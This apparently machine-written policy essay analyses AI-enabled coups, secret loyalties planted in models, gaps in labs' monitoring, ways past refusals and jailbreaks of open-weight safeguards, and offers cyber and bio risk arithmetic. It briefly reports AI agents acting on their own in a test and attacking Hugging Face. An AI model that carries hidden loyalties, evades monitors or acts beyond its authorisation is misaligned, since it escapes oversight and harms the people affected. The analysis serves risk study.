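They argue that a coup needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to carry out the new rulers' orders, and many more people have to keep collecting taxes and running services afterwards. Any of them can refuse, resign, work slowly or warn the public. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and prepared to storm the Russian parliament. Special forces commanders refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI agents and the machines they operate could do the work of these soldiers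 and officials, whoever controlled the agents would not need their cooperation.

People's refusal to cooperate is an unreliable check on attempts to seize power. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says that large bureaucracies have carried out terrible orders, and that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene. It also says that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but warns that AI could change this. Hadshar wrote the profile and co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, so it isn't independent support for that paper.

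### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a few people could gain this kind of control. In the simplest, a leader has agents built to obey them personally. For example, a president could demand military AI systems that follow presidential orders even after a court has ruled those orders illegal. This requires no new technique, because developers already train agents to follow instructions. But it is hard to do secretly, since the engineers who build the systems and the officials who buy them could object before the systems are used.

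A hidden loyalty gives people less chance to object. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that somebody deliberately builds into a model, without disclosing it, to advance a particular person's or group's interests. A narrow loyalty might activate only when a certain phrase appears and then trigger one fixed action. A broad one would operate all the time, and the model would choose how to advance those interests.

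In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers gave small open-weight models narrow loyalties. Audits based only on the models' outputs mostly missed these loyalties, but checks of the training data caught them. A coup would probably need a much broader loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) mentions a leading, publicly available model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A widely used model can evidently favour one person, but this behaviour alone doesn't prove that anyone trained it to do so.

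The third route is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government could keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to plan, persuade officials, design weapons or hack an army's systems. Mild forms of this are already normal. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and in June 2026 selected US companies and agencies regained access to Claude Mythos 5 before the public regained access to Fable.

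Open loyalty mainly requires control at the operator or government layer, while hidden loyalties usually start with the provider. Dividing agents among many operators would do little against a hidden loyalty, because every operator using the provider's model would get the loyalty with it, including those that download the model and run it themselves.

### One order to 100,000 agents

Suppose the head of a national agency wants to freeze the bank accounts of 5 million opposition supporters just before an election, which is illegal. The agency has 100,000 officials, and each would have to process 50 accounts. If each official has a 1 in 10,000 chance of warning a journalist or a judge beforehand, the chance that nobody does is:

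(1 − 1/10,000)^100,000 ≈ 1 in 22,000

Now suppose that 100,000 agents do the work, following standing instructions that five people can edit. If those five are as discreet as the officials, the plan stays secret 99.95% of the time. Even if each has a 10% chance of talking, it stays secret 59% of the time.

Agents also differ from human officials in how they refuse. If 30% of the officials refuse, 30% of the accounts stay open. Agents on the same model tend to respond to the same instruction in the same way, so either nearly all the accounts or very few are likely to stay open. The head of the agency can also test the order on one copy first. If that copy refuses, it won't resign or tell a newspaper, and the head can reword the order and try again.

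The comparison is a little too favourable to the officials, because their decisions aren't independent. Officials are more likely to obey when they expect their colleagues to obey, and fear can keep thousands of people quiet.

The order can still fail for other reasons, even if the agents are willing to carry it out:

| What must hold | How the order could fail |
|---|---|
| The agents are capable enough | They make too many mistakes, or the job needs people on the ground |
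| They have access to real institutions | The banks don't accept instructions from agents |
| Nobody detects the plan in time | An auditor or a bank notices and blocks it |
| No rival has comparable agents | Another organisation's agents expose or undo the freeze |

These four conditions are correlated, because a group with much better AI than everyone else would have more capable agents, find it easier to break into institutions and escape detection, and have no comparable rival. If each condition had a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold could be close to 50%, compared with about 6% if they were independent.

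### Would the agents obey?

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 24 American and Chinese models refused to help a user take power from someone else. On average, the models refused 23.6% of these requests. The rate rose from 13.8% when one person would lose power to 41.3% when a whole society would, but the models still helped with most attempts to take power from a society.

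These figures don't measure how often agents would obey an unlawful order. The users asked for advice and didn't mention any illegal means, and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. An agent given a clearly illegal instruction might refuse more often. Average refusal rates also varied by model, from about 1% to 35% across all types of request, including some unrelated to power, and a leader planning a coup could choose a compliant model.

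A leader could also reword a refused request. If each version had an independent 41.3% chance of refusal, the model would refuse five in a row only 1.2% of the time. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since a model that refuses because of the goal may refuse every version.

One remedy is to train agents to refuse unlawful orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that agents should reject illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. The law already expects this of human agents. An employee who commits fraud on a manager's orders is usually still to blame. If AI agents reliably refused, they would be a better check than the 100,000 officials, because all would refuse and none would fear losing a job.

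But whoever controls the model can change it to refuse less. Wu and colleagues used a model modified this way in their experiments, and a provider could do the same to its own. A leader could also hide the purpose of an order by sending each agent a few names and a forged court order. And if the government and the courts disagree about whether an order is lawful, someone has to decide whose view the agents follow.

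Plotters might also worry that the agents would act on their own, as OpenAI's did in its July 2026 test. 80,000 Hours suggests that this fear could deter people from using AI to seize power. This seems right for cautious people, but reckless ones might go ahead anyway, and they would have few human helpers left to restrain the agents if something went wrong.

### Could such an order succeed today?

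Agents can already do some of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects figures on how much research AI companies delegate to agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still made the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

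Freezing bank accounts is mostly software work, so agents might soon be able to do it well. But a coup will still need people willing to use force until armies and police forces have machines that can arrest those who protest against the freezes.

Getting access to institutions' systems is probably the biggest obstacle to using agents to seize power in the next few years. Banks, courts and armies are slow to approve new software, and they can limit what agents are allowed to do. Courts can also order a bank to reopen accounts it has closed, and a leader who wanted to defy them would need the support of soldiers or police. The usual reply is that competition will push institutions to approve agents sooner. For example, an army that fears its rival's autonomous weapons may deploy its own before testing them properly. Neither view is backed by direct evidence, since no army is publicly known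 to have given agents enough authority to test it.

AI companies are adopting agents much faster than armies are. Pistillo and colleagues report that the companies expect agents to take over all of their research and development, including the decisions, between 2027 and 2028. The report is about agents escaping human control, not about coups, but the same trend removes a check on the companies' leaders, because each job that passes to an agent leaves fewer employees who could refuse to build a hidden loyalty into a model or who could report the attempt.

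There is more evidence about detection, much of it worrying. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand. People review about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all records. Pistillo and colleagues also report that standard tests failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from some deliberately trained to misbehave. An order to freeze millions of accounts is much easier to notice, because customers would start complaining within hours. Secrecy would therefore help plotters most while they were preparing, and they would need to finish quickly once they began.

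No developer seems to have a commanding lead now. The three largest developers had similar amounts of computing power at the end of 2025, and Anthropic found that rival models could match Claude Fable 5 at identifying certain software vulnerabilities. Rivals with similar models could help banks defend their systems or look for hidden loyalties in each other's products.

Davidson and colleagues worry that one company could pull ahead if AI automated AI research. Pistillo and colleagues put the doubling time of AI capabilities at about four months. At that rate, a company three months ahead of a rival is about 1.7 times as capable. If automation cut the doubling time to one month, a three-month lead would make the company eight times as capable. Capability has no single unit, so these numbers only illustrate how the same lead in time could matter more. The rival would also speed up once it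 automated its own research, and might catch up before the leader could use its advantage.

Rivals are also less useful as a check if one government can command them all.

### When a government holds the control

80,000 Hours points out that giving governments more power over AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials to do so. The evidence about governments is better than the evidence about companies, because several states already use AI to watch or select people.

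*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six such systems. It draws on official documents, audits and investigative reports, so some of the details below come from journalists' sources, and governments may dispute them.

| System | Where and for what | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China: policing | Combined medical, location and other data to target Uyghurs for detention |
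| Sfera | Moscow, Russia: facial recognition on the metro | Police used it to detain 141 people over protests |
| Lavender | Gaza, used by Israel: recommending military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom: finding suspects | Police had wide discretion and followed inconsistent procedures |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, the Netherlands: detecting welfare fraud | In tests, it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
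| Flock Safety | United States: reading number plates | Vague reasons for searches made audits ineffective |

Sania and colleagues call a system centralised if senior officials control it and it draws on many sources of data. The Chinese and Russian systems were the most centralised. Few people outside the executive could block or restrict them, and Russian law exempts the police and security services from its limits on biometric data. Sfera began as a way to pay fares, but the state controlled it and had connected it to other records, so officials could use it against protesters without building anything new. Some Muscovites who had joined earlier protests said that police arrested them before major holidays, even though no protest had begun.

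The American system was the most fragmented, which made it hard to control. Businesses, residents' associations and police forces run Flock Safety cameras in over 6,000 cities, and it is often unclear which of them is responsible for misuse. Although ownership of the cameras was distributed, federal agencies could still get much of what the cameras recorded, and they have used informal data-sharing arrangements to get around state laws.

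Officials formally shut down only one of the six systems, Amsterdam's welfare system, after a series of audits found bias. This suggests that outside scrutiny, and officials willing to act on it, can matter as much as whether a system is centralised, though one case isn't enough to show that audits usually work.

The study is good evidence that both kinds of system can help repression, and that this doesn't require very advanced AI. In Xinjiang, simple rules determined who was detained. But the study can't show which kind is more dangerous on average, because the researchers chose six well-documented systems, most of them controversial, and looked for features that enabled abuse before considering those that prevented it. None of the six is a fleet of AI agents as defined here. None replaced the police or soldiers who acted on its results, so the claim that agents would remove that last human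 check is still untested.

### Companies between people and markets

A company can gain a great deal of power without breaking any law. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes platform agents, which act in the interests of the company that controls them, from agent advocates, which act only for their user. An online marketplace can already put its own products at the top of the page, but shoppers can scroll down or look elsewhere. Someone who asks an agent to buy a washing machine may never see the page. If the agent belongs to the marketplace, it can pick a machine from a seller who pays to be chosen, and the buyer may not know what else was available.

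A company's influence on each person could be too small to notice. Suppose 10 million households each spend $2,000 a year through one company's agent, and the company steers 5% of that money to sellers who pay it. The company would then redirect $100 a year per household, or $1 billion in total. If the same agent also chooses and summarises people's news, the company can influence their opinions too.

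Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to become the norm unless governments and developers intervene. Large platforms already have the users, the data and the money to buy or undercut competitors. An agent that has learned someone's habits over several years is also more useful than a new one, so people will find it hard to switch.

Good evidence shows that platforms use their position in this way. eBay, for example, identifies and prohibits attempts to share contact details, which would let buyers and sellers trade elsewhere. The claim that agents will make this worse is a prediction, and competition could stop it from coming true, at least for a while, since many business customers have already left OpenAI for its rivals. Ordinary users may find it harder to leave, because they have less time to compare agents and fewer ways to tell whether theirs is steering them.

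An agent advocate could run on the user's own computer or a private cloud server. It could compare sellers, block tracking and negotiate directly with other people's agents. But if it uses a platform company's model, the company still has control as the model's provider, and could alter the model to favour its own products. Kapoor and colleagues therefore call for wide access to computing power and capable models that platforms don't own, open standards, and rules to stop platforms shutting out competitors.

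Agent advocates serve only their users, so they reduce companies' power partly by giving more power to individuals, including those with bad intentions.

### Losing influence without a plotter

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence even if nobody tries to take it. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives both a reason to treat people well. If agents become cheaper than people, each company and ministry will replace some of its staff, often for sensible reasons. Institutions will then need people less and have less reason to listen to them.

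Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending, so a long general strike would ruin it. If taxes on AI companies later supply 90% of its revenue, a strike by everyone else would threaten at most the other 10%. The companies could threaten far more by moving abroad, so the government would have a stronger reason to listen to them than to its voters.

Distributing control among many operators doesn't prevent AI agents from replacing workers. If 10,000 competing firms control their own agents, each firm still has to cut costs to survive. Together they might replace workers faster than a monopoly would, since a monopoly can wait without losing business to competitors.

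The argument has no direct test yet. The nearest comparison may be with countries that depend on oil revenue, whose governments can fund themselves without taxing their people much. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, disputed that oil was the cause. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may protect people even when the government needs their taxes less.

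Democracies also look after many people who don't work, such as pensioners, partly because those people vote. This is a serious objection to the idea that governments only care about productive citizens. But a vote matters only if officials, police and soldiers respect the result. If agents take over those jobs, whether votes still matter will depend on who controls the agents.

People could also keep their votes but lose most of their influence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and people vote for whoever offers them the most material benefits. Voters are getting rich, so they have little reason to complain. Meanwhile, a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else believes. Nobody in this scenario has to give an unlawful order, so training agents to refuse such orders might not prevent it.

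## Does wide distribution make it easier for many people to do harm?

The more people who control capable agents, the more likely it is that one of them will use agents to cause a disaster. Suppose each of n people has a chance p of causing a particular disaster, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a country's power grid, and nobody's success or failure affects anyone else's. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

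1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The bracket is the chance that one person doesn't cause the disaster, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that nobody does. If p is 0.1%, the results are as follows:

| People with access | Chance of at least one disaster | Expected number of disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

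OpenAI has about a billion users. Even if only one in a million of them wanted to cause a disaster, that would be 1,000 people. The same formula worked in the public's favour in the example of the 100,000 officials, because only one of them had to warn a journalist.

The table doesn't show that one controller is safer overall. It gives a single controller the same 0.1% chance as everyone else, but someone who controls a large fleet could do kinds of harm that an ordinary user couldn't, including seizing power.

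### When the formula misleads

People who use the same model share its limits, so their chances of success aren't independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is good enough to help with the disaster, and that if it is, each person has a 1% chance of success. Each person's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one disaster among 1,000 people is now 10%, rather than the 63% it would be if their chances were independent. The expected number of disasters is still one, because about ten people succeed if the model is good enough. Attackers' chances are also linked when they copy each other, since one person who publishes a working method raises everyone else's chances.

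People are also not equally capable. If ten experts each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the other 990 people have none, the chance of at least one disaster is 65%, almost the same as before. Keeping the model from the ten experts would then remove the whole risk without restricting anyone else. Wide distribution adds most to the danger when the model reaches people who already intend harm, have some of the skill, and lack only what the model can provide. It adds much less when the model reaches a government's hackers, who may already have equally good tools.

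### The unilateralist's curse

People can also do harm with good intentions. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and where any one member can take a step that affects the rest. They show that if each member acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good for the group.

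For example, several AI developers might each decide whether to publish a model that is good at hacking. Publishing it would do more harm than good, with a value of −1 on some scale. Each developer's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and a developer publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single developer would mistakenly publish the model about 16% of the time.

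| Developers | Model published if any one can decide | Model published if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 11 | 85% | 0.4% |

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions. The winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, and so may have paid too much. Similarly, the developer who publishes first is likely to be the one who most underestimated the danger.

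The table assumes that the developers' errors are independent. If they all relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the figure for 11 developers would be between 16% and 85%.

An Effective Altruism Forum entry edited by Stefan Schubert (2022) lists real and possible examples of the unilateralist's curse, such as leaking information about weapons and introducing rabbits to Australia. It suggests that groups could avoid the curse by deciding together, discussing an action beforehand or deferring to each other's views.

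Deferring to the group has drawbacks too. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone is often beneficial, and whistleblowers are an obvious case. A rule requiring majority consent would have silenced the official who warned the journalist. The curse matters most when a step can't be undone, such as publishing a model's parameters, because the group then can't correct one member's mistake.

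### What a provider can do about misuse

A provider that keeps its model on its own servers can screen requests, monitor how customers use the model, ban accounts and withdraw the model. It can also give different people different levels of access, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos.

These measures work much better together than alone. If a filter catches 99% of harmful requests, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the provider bans the account after five blocked requests, the chance falls to about 5%. Someone who can open 20 accounts has a 63% chance again, so the ban helps only if new accounts are hard to get. A provider also can't see what its customers ask other providers' models, so an attacker can divide a job into harmless-looking parts and send them to several companies.

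A developer that publishes a model's parameters permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards on existing copies or take the model back, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but people who have the parameters can often reverse that training easily.

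Wide distribution can make harm easier even when a developer takes precautions. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on August 14 that Z.ai would delay publishing the parameters for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and would give selected security partners access first. Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen, but anyone who runs their own copy can leave those systems out.

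In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the published model's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests, but never got past those on Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and Claude's safeguards have failed before, as the Amazon researchers showed in June. But Anthropic could then retrain its filter and protect every Fable user against the same technique, which Z.ai can't do for copies that people have already downloaded.

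### How far behind are open-weight models?

Closed models usually reach a given level of ability first, and their providers can control who has that ability until an open-weight model catches up.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as a given open-weight model on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

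This lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. When Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on November 4, the lag was only 64 days, which better measures how long defenders had to prepare. But AI companies may have had equally good models in private before releasing them, which would make the true lag longer.

Other estimates of the lag differ somewhat. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that it averaged four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have tuned open-weight models to the public tests, or trained on the answers by accident, so the private tests are probably the fairer comparison.

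The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models in October 2026 on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160. The closed models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had scored 157 in March and 162 in April. Stewart cautions that some scores come from only a few tests. As with Kimi, the lag was shorter when the parameters came out. That was at the end of August, four to five months after the first closed models passed GLM-5.3's score.

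AISI's tests support this. In July it found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. That month CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2, the version before GLM-5.3, to be well behind the strongest American closed models. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks, about five months after that model's release.

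One of AISI's July tests was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from the previous November and cost roughly $46 per run, compared with $85 for the closed model. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far, but it cost only $1.19 per run, so an attacker could afford many failed attempts. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, so real attacks on well-protected companies would be harder.

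### What defenders can do with a few months

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to a comparable model.

Developers still have to fix a flaw after it is found. If they repaired half of the remaining flaws every two months, about 2,500 of the 10,000 would be left after four months and about 900 after seven. The repair rate is invented, but the example shows why a few more months can matter a good deal.

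In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had come so close to the leading models that restricting Mythos no longer made sense. That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren was right that restrictions couldn't last long, as GLM-5.3 soon confirmed. But a temporary restriction can be worthwhile if defenders use the time, and the number of flaws they found suggests they did.

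A head start helps less when the fix shows attackers where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the time between when Mozilla publishes a fix for Firefox and when users receive the update. In the experiments, GLM-5.3 used published fixes to build working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords, and a victim only had to load a malicious page. Firefox has about 200 million users, so developers now have a strong reason to deliver updates as soon as they publish the fixes.

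### Have attacks increased?

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

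This is the best evidence that wider access has already led to more attacks, and the timing fits, since GLM-5.3 became available just before September. But the agency didn't attribute the rise to any one model, and attackers were also getting access to closed models through resold accounts.

In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compared surveys that Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos carried out in June and September 2026. He found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

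The two findings are compatible. The second poll took place just as the rise in the UK was starting, only a few weeks after GLM-5.3 became available to download. The poll also covered individuals, who may never learn that someone has broken into their employer's network. And polls can miss moderate changes. With 1,000 people in each survey, for instance, a rise from 10% to 12% could be due to chance, even though it would mean a fifth more victims.

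In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his earlier view after a wave of critical vulnerabilities that people began calling "Black October". He cites a report that emergency security teams were strained, but thinks this may mean the system is working, with more people and money going into repairs. The number of published vulnerabilities is also a poor measure of harm, because it rises whether defenders or attackers find more flaws.

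Figures from security companies need similar caution. AAP's *IBM Study*, a press release from July 2026, attributes one in four malicious data breaches to AI-enabled attacks. Most of these involved faked voices or videos, or malicious software made with AI, so the figure doesn't measure attacks by agents. IBM also found that companies using AI and automation for security saved almost $2 million per breach on average, but IBM sells such products, and companies that buy them may be better protected in other ways too.

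### The case for giving everyone access

Supporters of wide access argue that defenders need the same tools as attackers. Z.ai argued that small security teams and developers of free software should have advanced tools, instead of a few companies deciding who gets them. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, used GLM-5.2 in its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article also reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the safety organisation SaferAI. A model that never refuses helps both attackers and defenders, since a defender often has to build an attack to check whether a flaw is real.

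Wide access also lets outsiders inspect a model. AISI notes that some safety research is possible only with the parameters. Such inspection could help people find hidden loyalties, but the audits that found them used the training data, which a developer can keep private even when it publishes the parameters.

People who hold their own copies of a model don't depend on a single provider for access. When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable and Mythos in June 2026, defenders who relied on them lost access along with everyone else, whereas no one could have taken away a model they had downloaded.

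In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue more broadly that societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. The lag figures partly support them. If any dangerous ability is likely to be downloadable within months, controlling access can only delay the danger, and society has to be able to cope when the delay ends. But favouring resilience doesn't necessarily mean favouring distribution, because a society can prepare its defences while still restricting the models. How much distribution helps depends on how fast defenders can act on what they learn from the models.

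### Cyberattacks

In cybersecurity, defenders can act quickly and can often search for flaws before attackers do. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and each search with a given AI model has an independent 80% chance of finding each one. If the developer never searches, an attacker with the same model finds about 80 flaws. If the developer searches once and fixes what it finds, the attacker finds about 16. After three rounds of searching and fixing, less than one flaw remains on average. The developer can then send the fixed version to every user at once.

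A developer can search a program for flaws before releasing it, while an attacker has to wait until it is released. With equal tools, a careful developer therefore gains more than an attacker does, which is a good argument for giving defenders wide access.

But many defenders are less careful. A hospital may run old equipment that nobody updates, and an attacker who finds 16 flaws needs only one to get in. The Firefox experiments also show that attackers can use a repair to attack users who haven't installed it yet. Wide distribution is likely to help large software companies with good security teams and hurt organisations that are slow to install updates, at least for the first few years.

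Most cyberattacks do limited damage that victims can repair, so the expected number of successful attacks matters more than the chance of at least one. If cheap models double the number of attempts, but better defences stop three quarters of the attacks that would once have succeeded, the number of successful attacks halves. An attack on a power grid or a water supply could do lasting harm, so the chance of even one success matters for those targets.

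### Biological weapons

Wide access to models helps defenders much less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. A developer can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, but protecting people from a new disease takes far longer. Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first approval in the West, which was exceptionally fast, and billions of people then had to receive them. In 11 months, a disease whose cases doubled every two weeks would grow to about 16 million times as many cases if nothing slowed it down.

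A lag of a few months is therefore much less useful in biology. Glasswing's defenders could look for flaws in existing software, but vaccine makers can't prepare for a disease when they don't know which one an attacker will choose. AISI also points out that the cyber figures don't show how far behind open-weight models are in biology. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks as well, and the model refused none of the test tasks involving biology that could be used for both medicine and weapons.

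The main protection against biological weapons at present is that they are hard to make. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested how much AI helps with the practical skill. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks.

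This is stronger evidence than a written test of a model's knowledge, because people had to do the work with their hands, but it is still limited. The models dated from mid-2025, and much more capable ones are available now. A trial of this size could also miss a substantial effect. If 5% of a group of 75 people completed the tasks without AI, the rate with AI would need to roughly triple for the difference to be clearly significant. The participants were also novices, so the trial can't show how much a model would help a trained biologist, who may need only a few pieces of advice.

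For a disease that could spread worldwide, the important figure is the chance of at least one success, which rises with every capable and malicious person who gets access. Restricting the most dangerous help with biology also hinders defenders less than restricting hacking tools does, because millions of organisations have software to protect, while relatively few laboratories develop vaccines, and a provider could check who they are.

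In biology, the argument for resilience is stronger than the argument for wide access. Better ventilation, stockpiles of masks and regular testing of sewage for new diseases would help against many pathogens, including natural ones, whichever AI model an attacker had used. People can build these defences without giving everyone a model that can help design a virus.

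## Which arrangements reduce both kinds of risk?

Some arrangements reduce one risk but increase another. Withholding a strong model from the public, for example, keeps it from criminals but leaves a few people with a tool that nobody else can match. Other arrangements, such as having a backup provider, reduce one risk and add little to the rest.

### Spare capacity with a second provider

A second provider can take over during an outage only if it has idle chips, and how many it needs depends on how concentrated the provider layer is. If n providers of equal size must be able to absorb the failure of any one of them, each needs spare capacity, as a share of its normal traffic, of:

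1 ÷ (n − 1)

To cover for the failure of any one provider, two providers of equal size would each have to double their capacity, while eleven would each need only 10% more. Backup therefore requires less spare capacity when control is spread across more providers.

Some companies, including the payments company Form3, already run their services on several clouds at once (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). An operator can similarly run its agents on models from two companies, but it has to test the agents on both models and trust a second company with its data.

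The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers to include terms on continuity, moving data elsewhere and termination, according to *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. These terms make it easier for firms to leave a provider, but they don't guarantee that another one will have the capacity to take them on.

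### Limits on dependence on one model

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove the risk from a model that everyone shares, and that only limits set in advance can. Suppose a shared model causes irreversible disasters at an average rate of Λ per year. The chance of at least one within T years is:

1 − e^(−ΛT)

At a rate of 2% a year, the chance over ten years is 18%. Halving the rate lowers that chance to 9.5%. Monitoring doesn't appear in the formula because Nagaraj and Lee assume that it can't intercept the irreversible action. Financial reserves protect banks because money can replace lost money, but they can't do the same for agents, because no reserve can make leaked medical records private again.

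Regulators could limit how many agents depend on one provider's model. Operators could also prevent their agents from taking the most dangerous actions. For example, a bank could make it technically impossible for an agent to send more than $10,000 without a person's approval, which would help whichever model the agent used.

Reed and colleagues similarly argue, from a legal perspective, that supervision after the event no longer manages risk effectively once AI acts autonomously. Microsoft funded their research, but they want regulation to cover AI suppliers, which does not obviously serve Microsoft's interests.

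The case against monitoring is slightly overstated. If a monitor records near misses, a provider can fix the flaw that caused them and lower Λ itself. Nagaraj and Lee also accept that monitoring works well against reversible harm.

Whether using several models helps is more disputed. In Ross and colleagues' trading experiment, models from different providers made similar errors, with an implied correlation of about 0.48. The table is based on that correlation and on the assumptions that outages are independent and that damage grows with the square of the error or of the share of agents stopped.

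| Providers with equal shares | Remaining damage from outages | Remaining damage from shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 74% |
| 4 | 25% | 61% |
| 8 | 13% | 55% |

Adding providers helps much more with outages than with shared mistakes. This fits with the limits that Nagaraj and Lee want, because a bad update affects one model, while nearly all models may share a tendency to follow trends. To reduce shared mistakes, a regulator would have to measure how similar models' errors are as well as count providers. The 0.48 figure comes from only seven models, so it isn't a sound basis for a rule.

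A limit on market share also doesn't determine how a provider's failure is spread across its customers. Suppose 100 banks use four providers, each with a quarter of the market. If every bank splits its agents equally among all four, one provider's failure stops a quarter of the agents at each bank. If each bank uses a single provider, the failure stops every agent at 25 banks. Splitting is better if banks can cope with losing a quarter of their agents, and much worse if they can't, because then all 100 are in trouble at once. The economist Wolf Wagner similarly argued in 2010 that banks that diversify their investments in the same way become more likely to fail at the same time.

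### Separating groups of agents

Separating a fleet of agents into groups acts at the operator layer. It slows contagion between agents, but it doesn't slow the spread of a bad update. It also makes cooperation harder. In a fleet of 10,000 agents divided into 16 equal groups, each agent can ask only the 624 others in its group for help.

Separating agents into groups also limits abuse by the people who control them, if each group has its own administrator and passwords. A thief or corrupt manager who gains control of one group can then direct 625 agents instead of 10,000. Separation is therefore one of the few measures that reduce risks from both concentrated control and connections between agents.

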